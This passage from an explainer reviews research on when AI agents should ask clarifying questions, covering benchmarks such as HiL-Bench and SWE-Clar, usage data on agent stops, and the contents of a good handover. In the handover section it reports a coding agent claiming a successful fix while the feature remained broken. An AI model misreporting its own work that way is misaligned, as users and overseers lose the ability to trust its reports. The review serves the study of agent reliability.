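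Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of comparison in *Value of Information* to decide when a model should ask. In four tasks, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives. The comparison can also help a model choose what to ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) values a question by how much the answer would improve the action, rather than by how much uncertainty it would remove. For example, the colour of the new shingles may be very uncertain, but knowing it wouldn't change the tax return.

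### Searching while waiting for an answer

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) extends the calculation to several agents that direct their questions to the same person. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Each agent can search for a missing fact, ask for it or work on parts of the task that don't need it. The calculation includes separate penalties for notifying the person, for having them answer and for delay.

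The chance that another search will succeed falls with every failure. If the fact is in the records with probability g, and each search finds it with probability s if it is there, the chance of success after k failures is

g × s × (1 − s)^k / (1 − g + g × (1 − s)^k).

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the roof invoice is in the client's files, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. At some point, asking the bookkeeper becomes more worthwhile than searching again.

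Having other work to do can be a reason to ask sooner. If the assistant can enter the gutters while it waits, the two-minute delay disappears and the question takes only two minutes. It can also keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the invoice first.

When several agents have questions, the best order depends on all of them, so scoring each agent separately can't always find it. Wang and colleagues' method approximates the best order by calculating how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. On 864 simulated sets of tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the minimum and 18–31% below that of three common rules. But the method relies on designers knowing the probabilities and people always answering correctly. It also doesn't account for people growing irritated as they answer more questions.

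### Coding agents with and without the chance to ask

Coding tasks suit experiments on clarification because researchers can hide part of a request and then test the finished program. In the experiments below, a language model or a scripted message stood in for the user. The results therefore show whether agents can get and use information, but not how people react to being asked for it.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) shortened 500 reports of software problems to remove important details. Agents worked from the full report, from the short one alone, or from the short one with instructions to question a simulated user. Asking questions significantly raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The simulated user knew which files needed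 changing, which may have made questions more useful than they would be with a real user.

Agents were much worse at recognising when to ask. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short report and chose whether to ask questions. When the instructions said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask questions for 44% of the short reports and asked needlessly for 8% of the full ones. Stressing that questions were critical to success cut these rates to 18% and 3%. The same instruction led Llama to ask questions for 93% of the full reports, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any wording. The researchers looked only at the first three turns, so they would have missed later questions.

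Asking more questions did not always get a model much more information. Qwen asked an average of six questions when instructed to ask, while Claude Sonnet 4 asked four and obtained almost as much information. Claude searched the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench*, made the gaps harder to notice. They planted three to five gaps in each of 300 coding and database tasks, and many of these gaps became apparent only once the agent had started exploring. In one database task, for example, the agent had to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The researchers chose gaps that an agent could hardly ever fill correctly by guessing.

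Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39% when it had to decide what to ask. On coding tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% on database tasks and from 67% to 1% on coding tasks.

These drops are large partly because missing one gap failed the whole task. An agent that resolves each gap with 80% probability will resolve all four in a task only 41% of the time, if its misses are independent. The researchers also measured needless questions. On database tasks, 54% of Claude's questions addressed a gap, and it resolved 61% of the gaps. GPT-5.4's questions were just as likely to address a gap, but it asked too few and resolved only 23% of the gaps.

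Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask clarifying questions, rewarding it both for resolving gaps and for avoiding irrelevant questions. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database work. *CONTRA* (2026) looks broadly for possible questions, then filters out unneeded ones in a separate step, without relying on the agent's own decision to ask. With a limit of five questions, it outperformed three other methods on all four coding agents tested.

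### Look around first, then ask before building

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of an answer changes as work progresses. They removed information from 84 task descriptions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps an agent usually needed with full instructions. The missing information included goals, such as what the agent should produce, and inputs, such as which data to use. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

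| When the information arrived | Tool use: goal | Tool use: input | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |
| After 10% of the steps | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| At the start | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |

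Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of the work, while information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. The first claim fits the tool-use tasks but not code repair, where learning the goal after 90% of the steps still raised success from 46% to 71%. The second claim also needs qualifying, because the gain from input information in the tool-use tasks had already shrunk to three points by the 30% mark. Each column is based on only 18 to 28 model-task combinations, and some code repairs were so short that all five answers arrived at the same step.

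Early answers did best overall, but agents may need to investigate before they know what to ask. In HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could inspect the database and 11% when it had only the written request.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents inspect the available files and question a simulated client before building anything. The 100 tasks came from freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. In one comparison, two models could instead alternate between asking and coding throughout the job. The table shows the share of tasks in which the finished software passed every test.

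| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions at any time | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Asking questions helped a lot, but agents performed much worse and understood the requirements less well when they could keep asking after they had started coding. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents confused old assumptions with newer answers. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) found a similar problem when a simulated user revealed requirements gradually, with agents forgetting some of them and breaking working code as feedback accumulated. Having a separate phase for questions may also have made the agents in SWE-Clar ask more carefully before committing to a design.

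This comparison used two of the weaker models in the study. The strongest of the nine, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of tasks when it asked before coding, and might cope better with later answers. But even with unlimited questions, the nine models typically got full details on only 34–54% of the requirements missing from the request. The bookkeeper's assistant should read the invoices, ask what the builders did, and then fill in the return. If it discovers another gap later, it should still ask, and also correct any entries based on the old assumption.

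### How often agents stop and users interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in.

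Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Another Claude model classified the reasons in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical details or correct Claude | 32% |
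| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Some of the 32% of interruptions in the top row may have answered questions that Claude Code should have asked. That category also includes corrections of plain mistakes, so 32% isn't the rate of missed questions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

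Agents differ widely in how often they ask questions. In 100 sessions per model on simulated office tasks, Gulati and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through, and Claude's 50%. But GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude, so an agent that asks often doesn't necessarily ask useful questions.

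### What a handover should contain

Sometimes the agent has to stop and give the work back. It has then completed some parts and left others open, and the person needs to know which are which. A useful handover from the bookkeeper's assistant might read:

- **Done:** "I entered the roof patch and the gutters as repairs. Both invoices are attached, and the totals match."
- **Uncertain:** "I haven't entered the skylight. The invoice doesn't say whether it replaced an old one."
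- **For you to decide:** "Ask the client which it was, then choose whether to deduct the cost this year or spread it."

Experiments support some of these elements. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that source links helped people reject wrong answers, which is a reason to attach the invoices. The coding experiments show that a specific question can get an agent the information it needs, but not that a person makes a better decision after reading one. The clinicians who missed treatments when the AI withheld a prediction are a reason to state plainly that the skylight is still open, though nobody has shown that doing so prevents the problem.

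The list of completed work also needs evidence. In SWE-Clar, a separate copy of each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. For 6–8% of all requirements, that copy explained the requirement correctly but the software failed the corresponding test. In one case, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly stated that invalid data should cause an error, then wrote code that turned one kind of invalid data into a valid empty list. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real coding sessions, one agent reported a successful fix, and the user then sent a screenshot of the feature still broken. "The totals match" is more useful than "I've finished the gutters", provided the assistant ran the check and shows the result.

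Karnatak and colleagues recommend an "Intelligent Handoff" for questions outside a specialised assistant's scope. The assistant would explain why it can't answer, suggest a type of tool rather than a particular product, and write a better prompt for the user to copy. They based this proposal on the interviews and haven't tested it. It seems reasonable for brainstorming, but if AVA abstains because it can't find evidence for a claim, sending the user to a general chatbot may get them the unsupported answer that AVA withheld.

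Researchers could test handovers by giving bookkeepers partly finished returns with one open item and one hidden mistake in the completed work. Some bookkeepers would get only "I couldn't finish this", some a list of what was done, and others the full three-part note, with or without the evidence attached. The researchers would measure how long the bookkeepers took, whether they resolved the open item correctly and whether they found the mistake. A clear note might help them work faster and resolve the open item, but also make them less likely to check the entries marked as done.
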